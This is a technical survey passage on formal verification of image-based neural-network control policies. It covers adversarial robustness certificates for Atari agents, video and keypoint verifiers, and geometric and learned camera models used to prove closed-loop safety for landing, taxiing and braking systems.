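The attack follows the network's gradient for ten steps to find an image in the box that makes the preferred action look bad. It reduced an ordinary network's Pong score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible −21, and none of that network's frames could be certified.

In Pong, the frame-by-frame certificates together guarantee the score of the whole game. If no permitted noise can change any action, the game unfolds exactly as it would without noise. A single uncertified frame removes this guarantee, because a different action there could lead to frames that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified score impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks.

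*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares SA-DQN with three later methods, RADIAL-DQN, WocaR-DQN and its own CAR-DQN. When trained on bounds, all four certified at least 89.8% of frames in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist at a radius of 1/255. RoadRunner was harder:

| Training method | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
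|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN, trained on attacks | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 | 0% |
| SA-DQN, trained on bounds | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 81.9% |
| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 95.6% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 99.4% |
| CAR-DQN, trained on bounds | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76.0% |

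Training took between 12 and 27 hours per agent on one consumer graphics card. The CAR-DQN agent trained on attacks kept most of its score at 1/255, yet the bounds certified none of its frames. The agent may well be robust on many of them, but its bounds are too loose to prove it. The scores at 3/255 and 5/255 come from attacks only, so a stronger attack could lower them. A stronger attack could also lower the score of 32,433 that *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) reports for RoadRunner at a radius of 20/255.

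The certified share also depends on how one measures it. SA-DQN's certified share on RoadRunner is 81.9% in the 2025 comparison but 47.5% in Zhang and colleagues' own table. The difference could come from tighter bounds or from games that passed through different frames.

A technique called smoothing can certify single actions, and some recent work uses it to certify the score of a whole run instead. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes how CROP, a 2022 framework, applies smoothing to single actions by averaging the network's action values over many copies of the frame with random noise added. A slight change to the frame barely changes this average, because the noisy copies of the two frames mostly overlap. If the best action leads by a wide enough margin, no small change can overturn it. The argument works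 for a network of any size because it needs no layer-by-layer bounds. In practice, a finite sample gives only an estimate of the average, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents for certificates of this kind and certifies their expected score in Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. The 2026 work on risk-sensitive learning extends such guarantees to measures that weight bad runs more heavily than an average does. These measures are closer to a safety requirement, but a guaranteed score doesn't rule out a particular forbidden action.

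### A stable action can still be the wrong one

The certificates for SA-DQN and its successors show that the policy's action stays the same throughout the box. Whatever action the policy chose on the recorded frame counts as correct, so a policy that coasts on every frame would have a certification rate of 100% at any radius.

The Atari results show that a more stable policy does not always play better. In Freeway, SA-DQN was certified on every frame but scored 30, while the ordinary network scored 34 without an attack. In RoadRunner, the CAR-DQN agent trained on bounds had the best score at 1/255 but the lowest certification rate of the four methods trained on bounds.

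A stability certificate yields a safety proof only if we also know the state in which the camera recorded the frame and check that the action is permitted there. The proof then covers only one small box around that frame. A certification rate counts such boxes around frames from test games, whereas the queries about state variables in the earlier sections covered every state in a continuous region.

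Requiring stability can also be stricter than safety requires. If the policy switches from gentle to hard braking somewhere in the box, its action is unstable, but it never coasts, which is the forbidden action. The safety query should test whether any image in the box leads to the forbidden action, rather than whether the action can change.

Everett and colleagues note that image classification usually treats all wrong answers as equally bad, whereas some of a policy's wrong actions are much worse than others. A wrong action also changes the inputs the policy receives next.

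### Bounding the joint error of several outputs

Some image networks estimate positions instead of choosing actions, so a safety constraint can set the largest acceptable error. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies networks that locate keypoints, such as points on a parked aircraft. For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores for where the point might be, and the highest-scoring location is the estimate.

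Earlier methods checked each keypoint separately. This can be too strict, because the next step of the calculation often depends on several points together. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a lorry from the gap between its two rear lights, and the gap may be wrong by at most 2 pixels. If e₁ and e₂ are the horizontal errors of the two lights, the requirement is

−2 ≤ e₂ − e₁ ≤ 2

A check that treats each light separately has to limit each error to 1 pixel, since errors of 1 and −1 already change the gap by 2. It would reject errors of 3 pixels in the same direction for both lights, even though they leave the gap exactly right. Luo and Liu allow any set of linear inequalities on all the keypoint errors together, so they can state the requirement on the gap directly.

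Luo and Liu use the set of all blends of a recorded image and several altered versions of it, like the three-image set for the moving bar. A verifier computes an over-approximation of the heatmaps that the network can produce from these images, and a mixed-integer program searches it for heatmaps whose highest scores lie at forbidden locations. If the program finds none, the network is certified. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the over-approximation can include heatmaps that no image in the set produces. The method is therefore sound but not complete. They report that it still certified networks under strict error limits where separate checks failed.

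Unlike a stability certificate, the inequalities describe what the later calculation requires. However, the set of images is still local because it contains only blends of the supplied images, not every view of the aircraft.

### Motion across frames

The Atari certificates above come mostly from still images. The agents in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the earlier paper on CAR-DQN, act on every fourth frame and receive it without stacking, so the network has no sequence of images from which to infer velocity.

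Many constraints depend on velocity, which a stack of frames shows only through the order of the frames. If the lorry is at pixel 4 in one frame and pixel 3 in the next, it is getting closer, and if the order is reversed, it is moving away. A constraint such as "brake if the lorry is approaching" therefore has to relate the frames to each other.

A pixel box around a stack of frames lets every pixel in every frame vary independently, which can erase slow movement. If the bar moves by a tenth of a pixel, pixels 3 and 4 change from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). With a radius of 0.05, both frames can become (0.95, 0.05), and the bar appears to stand still. A radius of ε can hide a movement of up to 2ε pixels per frame, which is less than a hundredth of a pixel at ε = 1/255 but about a sixth at 20/255. A distant lorry may well move more slowly than that. If noise can make two stacks identical, no policy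 can pass a check that requires different actions for them.

Noise that is the same in every frame can't hide the movement, because it cancels out when one frame is subtracted from the next. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) use this kind of restriction in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*. They argue that real disturbances, such as a sticker on a road sign, persist from frame to frame and may affect only a patch of the image.

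Shared noise also tightens the bounds. Suppose a unit in the first layer applies the weights w₁, …, w_D to the same pixel in D frames. The noise can then move the unit's sum by at most

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|) if it is independent in each frame

ε|w₁ + … + w_D| if it is shared

For a unit that subtracts one frame from the next, with weights −1 and 1, the first expression is 2ε and the second is 0. On clips of ten handwritten digits, shared noise made the first-layer bounds about 1.2 times tighter, and the bounds in later layers were tighter by roughly the same factor. The formula doesn't tighten the bounds further after the first ReLU layer, because the method then stores a separate range for each unit.

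Every video with shared noise of size ε also lies in the ordinary pixel box of radius ε, so shared noise is the weaker form of attack, although Varghese and colleagues at one point call it more powerful. The certificate for shared noise is easier to obtain because it covers fewer videos.

### What verifiers have proved about video classifiers

Researchers have mostly verified networks that classify short clips, not policies that act on them. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2020) measure changes in optical flow, which describes how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Moving the bar by one pixel changes the flow only slightly, even though it changes two pixels by the largest possible amount. Their network extracts features from each frame and combines them over time with a recurrent part.

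Wu and Kwiatkowska look for the maximum safe radius, the largest change in optical flow that is certain not to alter the classification. They assume a limit on how fast the network's output can change, so they only have to check a finite grid of flows, much as in the δ-decidability proof. They set up the search as a game in which one player picks a flow and the other picks which parts of it to change. Gradient search finds changes that alter the classification, which gives an upper limit on the safe radius. A systematic search raises the lower limit at the same time, and the user can stop when the two limits are close enough. Wu and Kwiatkowska applied the method to UCF101, a collection of videos of human activities. *When to Trust AI* (2023) illustrates it with a clip of a hammer throw.

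Sasaki, Robinette and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, introduced VideoStar, which represents a set of videos as

v = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

Here c is the original video, the vₖ are videos of possible changes, and linear inequalities limit the coefficients αₖ. Changing the brightness of the whole clip needs only one coefficient, while a pixel box needs one for every pixel in every frame. VideoStar is now part of the verification tool NNV. *NNV3* (2026) describes support for larger video architectures such as C3D and I3D, but still identifies input size as a significant obstacle.

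According to Varghese and colleagues, VideoStar achieved these results on 215 clips of 16 frames:

| Radius | Clips verified | Average time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.2% | 222 s |
| 2/255 | 74.9% | 460 s |
| 3/255 | 57.2% | 1,044 s |

At 30 frames per second, 16 frames make about half a second of video, which the verifier took between 4 and 17 minutes to check. The clips were also simpler than real video, because each one repeated a single photograph of a traffic sign with slight random shifts to imitate a moving camera.

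Varghese and colleagues report higher shares for one version of their own method, in less than 0.2 seconds per clip. That version tests a finite sample of points and, as they say themselves, doesn't prove anything about the points in between. One of its figures, 99.98%, isn't even a possible share of 215 clips. Their sound methods produced the certificates below, for 30-frame colour clips of 32 by 32 pixels, or 92,160 input values. The percentages count clips that the network classified correctly and the method certified:

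| Task | Accuracy without noise | Plain interval bounds, 0.001 | Plain interval bounds, 0.0001 | Patch method, 0.01 | Patch method, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five human activities | 74.4% | 0% | 20.0% | 12.3% | 19.4% |
| Three steering directions | 84.2% | 0% | 70.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The steering network is the closest of these to a policy, because it predicts a steering direction from a driving video. Its result looks strong compared with plain interval bounds, partly because the patch method uses better bounds and partly because it restricts where the noise can appear. The radii are also tiny. One brightness step is about 0.004, so a radius of 0.001 is a quarter of a step and 0.01 is two and a half steps. Varghese and colleagues explain that certifiable radii tend to shrink as clips get longer, because each extra frame adds pixels that independent noise can change.

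They left the full CROWN method out of their comparison because it ran out of memory even on clips with 320 input values. This is surprising because CROWN-based tools in VNN-COMP handle photographs with 3,072 values. The failure may be due more to the implementation or the network's layers than to the input's size.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy receives one frame at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier ones in a list of numbers, its memory. Its action depends on both:

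new memory = g(old memory, frame)

action = π(new memory)

A one-step query about such a policy has to specify which memories can occur with which frames. If the memory may take any value, the solver will find combinations that never arise. Suppose a policy remembers the bar's last position and brakes if the bar has moved left since then. For a bar now at pixel 3, the solver can choose a remembered position of 3, so the policy detects no movement and coasts. This is a false alarm if the bar was at pixel 4 a moment ago.

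One can avoid such false alarms by starting from a known memory and unrolling the policy over a fixed number of frames. NNV already supported recurrent networks with sequences of fixed length, and *NNV3* adds an analysis for time-dependent networks that lets the sequence length vary within limits. In either case, the query has to contain the whole sequence of frames, and a camera could never produce most sequences of images. The simplest way to describe the sequences it could produce is to use the state. The law of motion gives the next distance and speed, and a camera model turns them into the next frame.

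## Camera models derived from geometry

The simplest camera model is the pinhole, which treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes on its way to a flat image. Suppose an object's edge lies X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead. In the image it appears

u = fX/Z

pixels to the right of the centre, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. The same formula gives the vertical position if X is replaced by the height above the axis.

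Suppose f is 500 and a lorry's edge lies 1 metre from the axis. The edge appears 25.0 pixels from the centre at 20 metres and 23.8 pixels at 21 metres. Since u falls as Z grows, the edge appears between those two positions at every distance in between. The query now ranges over a single number, Z. The pixels remain in the formula only as intermediate results, like the values of hidden units.

### From a distance to an action

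Suppose the lorry is white (1), the road is black (0), and a pixel's brightness is the share of it that the lorry covers. In the row of pixels to the right of the centre, numbered from 0, pixel 23 extends from 23 to 24. If the distance is between 20 and 21 metres, the row looks like this:

| Pixel | Possible brightness |
|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.81 to 1 |
| 24 | 0 to 1 |
| 25 and above | 0 |

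Only two pixels are uncertain. A pixel box around the frame recorded at 20.5 metres would need a radius of 0.61 to cover the same movement, and it would let every pixel vary by that much.

The policy then takes these ranges as input. Suppose it adds up the brightness values in the row and brakes if the total is at least 23. The total lies between 23.8 and 25, so the policy brakes at every distance in the range.

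If the camera can turn, sine and cosine enter the formula. After a turn to the right by an angle θ, the edge appears at

u = f(X cos θ − Z sin θ) / (X sin θ + Z cos θ)

At 20 metres, a one-degree turn moves the edge from pixel 25.0 to pixel 16.3, whereas a one-metre change in distance moves it by only about one pixel. A proof therefore needs much narrower ranges for angles than for distances. Most of the systems below restrict how the sensor can turn.

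### A robot that steers by laser

An early system of this kind avoids the division by Z because its sensor measures distances directly. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies a robot that moves among straight-edged obstacles on a flat, known map. The robot's LiDAR scanner always faces the same way. It sends out laser beams in evenly spaced directions and measures how far each travels before it hits something.

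If a beam points east and hits a wall along the line x + y = 10, a robot at (x, y) measures a distance of 10 − x − y. This distance is a linear function of the robot's position as long as the beam hits the same wall. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the map into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. They find the borders by drawing lines from each obstacle corner in the direction opposite to each beam. A map with 12 corners has 137 regions for 8 beams and 142,487 regions for 298 beams, and the larger partition took 87 seconds to compute.

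Within a region, the sensor adds only linear equations to the query. The solver uses satisfiability modulo convex programming, a method related to SMT. A Boolean solver picks which ReLUs are active, and a convex optimiser checks whether any position is consistent with that choice. If none is, the optimiser returns a small set of conflicting conditions, which rules out many other choices.

In each query, the solver checks whether the robot can move from one region to another in a single step. Sun and colleagues draw a graph with a link for every move that the solver can't rule out. They mark the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, then mark every region with a link to an unsafe one, and repeat this until there are no more regions to mark. A robot that starts in an unmarked region never hits an obstacle.

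Before these queries, a preparatory step lists the combinations of active ReLUs that can occur in a region. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of about 4.3 billion combinations were possible in the region tested. The step speeds up the later queries greatly, but its own cost depends heavily on the network's depth:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible combinations | Time for one region |
|---|---|---|---|
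| 1 | 102 | 68 | 43 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 293 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 8,813 s |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 12,533 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 12,620 s |

A network with 62 neurons in three layers took three and a half hours for one region of the map. Sun and colleagues give times for single regions and single moves, but not for a complete safety proof.

### A runway as a ReLU network

A camera image does require the division by Z, which no ReLU network can compute exactly. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) considers a policy that lands an aircraft using a 16-by-16 binary image showing only the two edges of the runway. It describes the aircraft's state by the points in the image where each runway edge begins and ends, instead of by position and pitch. Calculating these points requires the division, the sine and the cosine, but that happens outside the network.

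Given the two end points, it remains to determine which pixels the line between them crosses. A line segment crosses one side of a pixel if two pairs of numbers have opposite signs, and each of these numbers is a linear function of the new coordinates. (One coordinate is a product of the others, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry supply as an extra input.) A ReLU network can compare signs, because a and b have the same sign exactly when

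|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0

and |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The camera thus becomes a network with weights that follow from the geometry, and joining it to the policy gives a single network from state to action.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. That can't be exactly true everywhere, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, while a pixel that is either 0 or 1 has to switch abruptly between the two values.

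The camera network is also much larger than the policy. It needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 in total, while the policy has two layers of 128 units. For a 100-by-100-pixel image, the camera network would need 1.36 million ReLUs.

To check the closed loop, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. They first calculated how much the policy's action could vary within a cube without leading the aircraft into a specified unsafe region within 20 steps (two seconds of flight). They found a generous margin of 1.1 radians per second (about 63 degrees per second) of pitch rate in either direction. Each margin they tried took up to 7,000 seconds to calculate. A neural-network verifier called PeregriNN then checked that the action stayed within the margin, taking an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about 3.6 days.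 Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the policy was safe, but the running times they show cover only cubes 1 to 500 and a random sample of 100.

### Positions that produce the same image

The jumps that trouble a ReLU network can also make verification easier. If a pixel is simply on or off, the image of the lorry doesn't change while its edge stays within one pixel. The edge is in pixel 24 when

24 ≤ 500/Z < 25

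which holds for every distance above 20 metres and up to 20.83 metres. The policy receives the same image at all these distances, so running it once gives its action for all of them. Farther away the ranges are longer. The edge is in pixel 5 from just over 83 metres to 100 metres.

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues built a verifier on this idea in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Their drone flies through a computer-generated scene made of coloured triangles, with its camera always facing the same way. Z3 picks a camera position in the starting region, and the program finds all the positions from which every corner of every triangle falls in the same pixel as before. The program removes those positions from the region and Z3 picks another, until no positions are left. The conditions are easy to handle because multiplying the inequality above by Z makes it linear, and the same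 works in three dimensions.

For each group of positions, the program renders one image, runs the policy on it, and moves the whole group by the resulting action. It then divides the new region in the same way. The process always ends because the drone must make some minimum progress towards its target at every step. The program reports "safe" if and only if every flight from the starting region reaches the target without a collision.

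The policy can be a network of any size or type, since the program doesn't analyse its internals. The running time depends on the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps and also rises with the resolution. With a focal length of 5,000 pixels instead of 500, a lorry 20 metres away could move only 8 centimetres before the image changed. Habeeb and colleagues found the basic method effective in scenes with around 100 triangles.

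The method also relies on a simplified way of drawing that moves each corner of a triangle to the corner of a pixel. If a pixel's brightness instead depended on how much of it an object covers, as in the first example, almost any movement would change the image slightly, so the regions with identical images would be tiny.

### A range of colours for each pixel

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, a follow-up by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, calls the exact division into regions intractable for complex scenes. It replaces the division with an interval image, which, like the table for the lorry, stores a range of red, green and blue values for each pixel.

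The method first finds every possible image of each triangle separately, which requires far fewer regions than doing this for the whole scene. It also records the triangle's minimum and maximum depth at each pixel. A triangle can be left out at a pixel if another one is certain to be in front of it. In one example, a red triangle covers a pixel from every camera position at a depth of 10 to 10.5, and a green triangle is at a depth of at least 20, so the pixel is certainly red.

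At another pixel, the red triangle, the green triangle or the white background may appear, depending on the position. The ranges for red, green and blue then all run from 0 to 255, so they include blue and black, which never appear at that pixel. This over-approximation makes the method fast, and Habeeb and colleagues prove that it never leaves out a real image.

The policy chooses from a few directions, such as left, straight and right. For each one, α,β-CROWN checks whether any image within the ranges could make the policy choose it, and the program follows every direction that remains possible. If a path hits an obstacle, the program traces it back and divides the region into smaller parts to check whether the collision is real. If the result is still inconclusive, it uses the exact regions. According to Habeeb and colleagues, the method can handle scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

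### Keeping the pixels tied to the state

Giving each pixel its own range loses the connection between pixels, as the eight-pixel strip from the previous section shows. As the bar slides from pixel 3 to pixel 4, each of these pixels takes every value from 0 to 1. The interval image therefore includes a strip that never occurs, in which both pixels are 1. Policy B calculates the bar's position as 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + 8·x₈ and brakes if the result is at most 5. For that strip it gets 3 + 4 = 7 and coasts, so the check raises a false alarm.

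The false alarm disappears if the verifier stores each pixel as a function of the bar's movement, as in a parametrised change, because the two pixels then can't both be 1. When a pixel isn't a linear function of the state, the verifier can enclose it between two linear functions, as CROWN does with ReLUs. When the lorry is between 20 and 21 metres away, two straight lines can enclose the curve 500/Z for its edge with a gap of only 0.015 pixels. Over a range of 10 to 30 metres, the upper line would be more than 8 pixels too high in the middle, so the verifier still has to split wide ranges.

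*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applied such bounds to policies trained by reinforcement learning on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum, and swinging up a two-link arm called Acrobot. The policies were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers.

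Estornell and colleagues divide the picture into its moving parts. In Acrobot, the first link rotates about a fixed point. The second link rotates by its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first. For each link, a program called DeepG calculates two linear functions of these movements for every pixel, one that is never above the true brightness and one that is never below it. It does the same for the link's mask m, which is 1 where the link covers the pixel and 0 where it doesn't. The parts are then combined, and for a single object the rule is

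pixel = m · object + (1 − m) · background

CROWN bounds these products and propagates the bounds through the policy to get a range of actions. The law of motion turns this into a range of next states, which is the starting point for the next step.

Calculating the bounds on the images for one step took these times, in seconds:

| Image size | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
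| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

Increasing the image size from 25 by 25 to 100 by 100 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 16 but the time by only 3.6 to 12.

The reachable sets were useful for several steps, then became too wide. For Acrobot, they widened fastest with the largest images. Resolution may not be the cause, because each image size had its own policy, and the one for large images may have behaved less predictably. The experiments measured how closely the sets fit simulated runs and did not prove that a policy avoids a particular forbidden state.

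### Could dReal answer such a query?

dReal accepts sine, cosine and division, provided that the divisor stays away from 0, so it could take the pinhole formula without any change of coordinates. For the lorry, the query would be

∃ Z in [20, 21]: u = 500/Z ∧ total brightness = u ∧ total brightness < 23

and one interval evaluation would return Unsat. Pixels that jump from 0 to 1 aren't continuous functions, but a formula can describe them with "or": either the edge has passed the pixel and its value is 1, or it hasn't and the value is 0.

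However, none of the systems above uses dReal. Sun and colleagues use their convex-programming solver, Santa Cruz and Shoukry use PeregriNN, and the others use Z3, α,β-CROWN or CROWN.

dReal would have to split only the state variables, because they determine every pixel. But it would also have to calculate ranges for the whole network, and those become loose in deep networks. The tolerance δ causes a further problem, as it applies to every pixel's equation. If a unit in the first layer has a weight of 0.1 for each of 1,024 pixels, a δ of 0.001 can shift its sum by about 0.1. A formula with few free variables can therefore still produce many spurious answers.

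### Texture, weather and other traffic

Cai and colleagues object that geometric camera models don't apply to complex scenes. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that bounds from geometry work well in structured settings, such as landing on a runway or keeping to a lane, but poorly elsewhere. Both teams develop learned camera models, the main alternative, but the systems above support their criticism, since the scenes consist only of polygons, two runway edges, coloured triangles or a few moving links.

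Santa Cruz and Shoukry concede that their model can't include image noise and may not match realistic scenes exactly. They want to add more complex shapes and uncertainty about the camera and the environment. They defend using geometry by arguing that other camera models have been tested only on samples, so those models aren't guaranteed to match the camera.

Habeeb and colleagues answer that results from synthetic scenes often carry over to reality. In their first paper they cite track tests in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. This supports using simulation to find problems, but the other 6.7% were unsafe on the real track, and a proof about the simulated scene would not have revealed this. Their interval images allow much more detailed scenes, but the user still has to supply every triangle and its colour.

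Known texture is therefore not an obstacle in principle. Unknown appearance is harder, though a formula can include some of it. If the lorry's brightness c can be anything from 0.3 to 1, the total brightness of the row is c·u, which ranges from 7.1 to 25, and the solver returns Sat. The counterexample is real, because the policy does coast towards a dark lorry. Adding the variable c exposed a fault that the original query could not reveal because it assumed a white lorry.

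Estornell and colleagues include brightness and contrast in their definition of a transformation in the same way, but their experiments vary only the movement. They say their method suits simulations, where the state is known and the picture divides neatly into parts, and that real scenes would need further guarantees.

Every additional effect needs its own variables and formula. A second car adds at least its position, and the formula must also determine which vehicle hides the other. Rain on the lens or spray behind a lorry would need a separate description for every drop, so researchers who want to include such effects usually train an image generator on recorded frames instead.

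## Learned camera models

A learned camera model is a neural network that turns a state into an image. Researchers train it on pairs of states and frames, so nobody has to list the triangles in a scene or write a formula for spray. After training, its weights stay fixed, like the policy's, and the two networks can be joined end to end as one. With g for the camera model and z for its latent inputs, the query becomes

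∃ s in U, z in Z: policy(g(s, z)) = the forbidden action

As with a geometric camera model, the pixels are only intermediate results. The free numbers are the state variables and the latents, and Z is the range of latent values that the proof covers.

### A runway in 16,384 cells

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this construction to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) The state has two variables, the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A neural network estimates both from a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, taken by a camera on the wing, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

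φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

This controller does not come from reinforcement learning, but the method works the same way however a network got its weights.

Katz and colleagues trained the camera model on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading. The same position and heading can produce different images because the dashes of the centre line move through the picture as the aircraft rolls forward. The model represents this variation with two latent variables.

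The camera model is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). It takes a state and random latents and outputs an image. The GAN's other network, the discriminator, takes an image and its state and outputs the probability that the image is real. The two networks train against each other, which makes the generated images increasingly hard to distinguish from recorded ones.

Most verifiers could not handle the generator's layers, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce its images. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it then seemed to produce only images of the gaps between dashes. A proof about that network would not have covered the frames that show a dash, and the verifier's output would not have revealed that omission.

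The joint network has four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues considered positions up to 11 metres from the centre line and heading errors up to 30 degrees, and divided them into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted latents. They used the law of motion to convert this range into a rectangle of next states, and linked the cell to every cell the rectangle touched. A cell is safe if no chain of links leads from it past the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centre line. Sun and colleagues used a similar graph for their laser-guided robot.

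The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is fairly small. The method could not decide whether some cells near the edges are safe, where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn back. From any start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks for 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line. The set then stops changing, so the proof covers all later times.

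These results depend on the choice of Z. The latents ran from −1 to 1 in training, but the first verification results showed that the generator often produced images with odd artefacts near the ends of that range. Katz and colleagues therefore narrowed it to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible latent pairs. The artefacts were a good reason to narrow the range, but no physical quantity determined the cutoff.

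### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues identified two causes of looseness in this procedure, which they call one-step error and multi-step error.

One-step error arises because the procedure calculates the range of actions separately and then combines it with the range of states, as if every action could occur in every state of the cell. Suppose an aircraft is at most 1 metre from the centre line, and in each second the policy moves it half of the way back:

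u = −p/2

next p = p + u

The true range after one second is −0.5 to 0.5. But p ranges from −1 to 1 and u from −0.5 to 0.5, so adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5. By this calculation the aircraft may be drifting away from the line, when in fact it is always getting closer.

Cai and colleagues reduce this error by composing the joint network with the law of motion, so that the combined network outputs the next state. A verifier that carries expressions through the layers then gets p − p/2 = p/2, which has the exact range.

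Cai and colleagues' first attempt at this on the runway failed because the law of motion contains a tangent. α,β-CROWN's first bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they went past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, a verifier that calculates the output set of a ReLU network exactly and records how each output depends on the inputs. They then replaced the sine and tangent with linear functions plus a margin for the error.

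Multi-step error comes from rounding. After each step, the procedure replaces the calculated set with every grid cell that the set touches, and the next step starts from those whole cells. The emergency-braking system, Cai and colleagues' other case study, shows how harmful this can be. Its grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres of distance by 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the policy chooses an action every 0.05 seconds.

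A car in the slowest, most distant cell moves at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 metres in one step. That is enough to reach the next cell, so the calculation adds that whole cell, which extends 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle. The same happens at every step, so the car appears to approach at 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 metres per second, although its speed is at most 0.3. After 99 steps, the calculated set includes the cell next to the obstacle.

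Unrolling several steps into one network makes rounding less frequent, because it happens only after the last step. Each step needs its own latents, since the image can vary from step to step. The unrolled network therefore has six inputs for two steps on the runway, and 14 for three steps of the braking system, which uses four latents per step.

On the runway, the two changes had these effects:

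| Method | Reachable cells two steps after starting in one cell | Reachable cells at convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' procedure | 55 | 661 |
| Composition | 40 | 383 |
| Composition with two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 |

The tighter result increased the total computing time from 51 hours with composition alone to 3,955 hours with two steps unrolled. Whether the extra time is justified depends on how much margin the system leaves. All three methods proved that the aircraft settles near the centre line. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only the unrolled version could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

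### Braking twenty times a second

In the braking system, one network estimates the distance to a stationary car from a 32-by-32 frame. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking force. The moving car must stop before it reaches the stationary one. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each of the 10,000 cells and found a collision from 3,463 cells, which left 6,537 that might be safe.

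Without unrolling, they could not prove any cell safe. Unrolling two steps let them prove 384 cells safe, and three steps 2,669, which left 3,868 unproven. Beyond three steps, the network became too large for α,β-CROWN to analyse in a practical time.

They then let the policy decide less often. Braking became slightly worse, and the number of cells with a simulated collision rose by 1.7% at ten decisions a second and by 4.4% at five. Verification became much easier. Arranged by the time that passes between two roundings, the numbers of cells proved safe are:

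| Time between roundings | 20 decisions a second | 10 decisions a second | 5 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0 | | |
| 0.10 s | 384 | 390 | |
| 0.15 s | 2,669 | | |
| 0.20 s | | 2,892 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | | 5,739 | |
| 0.40 s | | | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | | | 6,035 |

Two settings with the same time between roundings give almost the same number of proofs, although one's joint network contains twice as many copies of the camera model and policy as the other's. The rounding therefore seems to have blocked far more proofs than the images did. This would also explain why a later method that does not round to a fixed grid did much better on the same networks.

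### A camera model without latents

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves latents out of its camera model because they widen every range that a verifier calculates. The model receives only the state and always produces the same image for it. The first version covers three standard control tasks: CartPole (a cart balances a pole), MountainCar (a car has to get up a hill) and Pendulum. A 2026 revision adds an emergency-braking system.

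All four policies come from reinforcement learning and receive one greyscale frame of 96 by 96 pixels, or 9,216 numbers. Going by their layers, both networks are small, with about 31,000 weights and biases in the camera model and about 37,000 in the policy.

The camera model's training minimises a sum of two errors. One compares the generated image with the recorded one pixel by pixel and gives more weight to dark pixels, because the objects that matter in these tasks are mostly darker than the background. The other compares the policy's actions on the two images:

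(policy(generated frame) − policy(recorded frame))²

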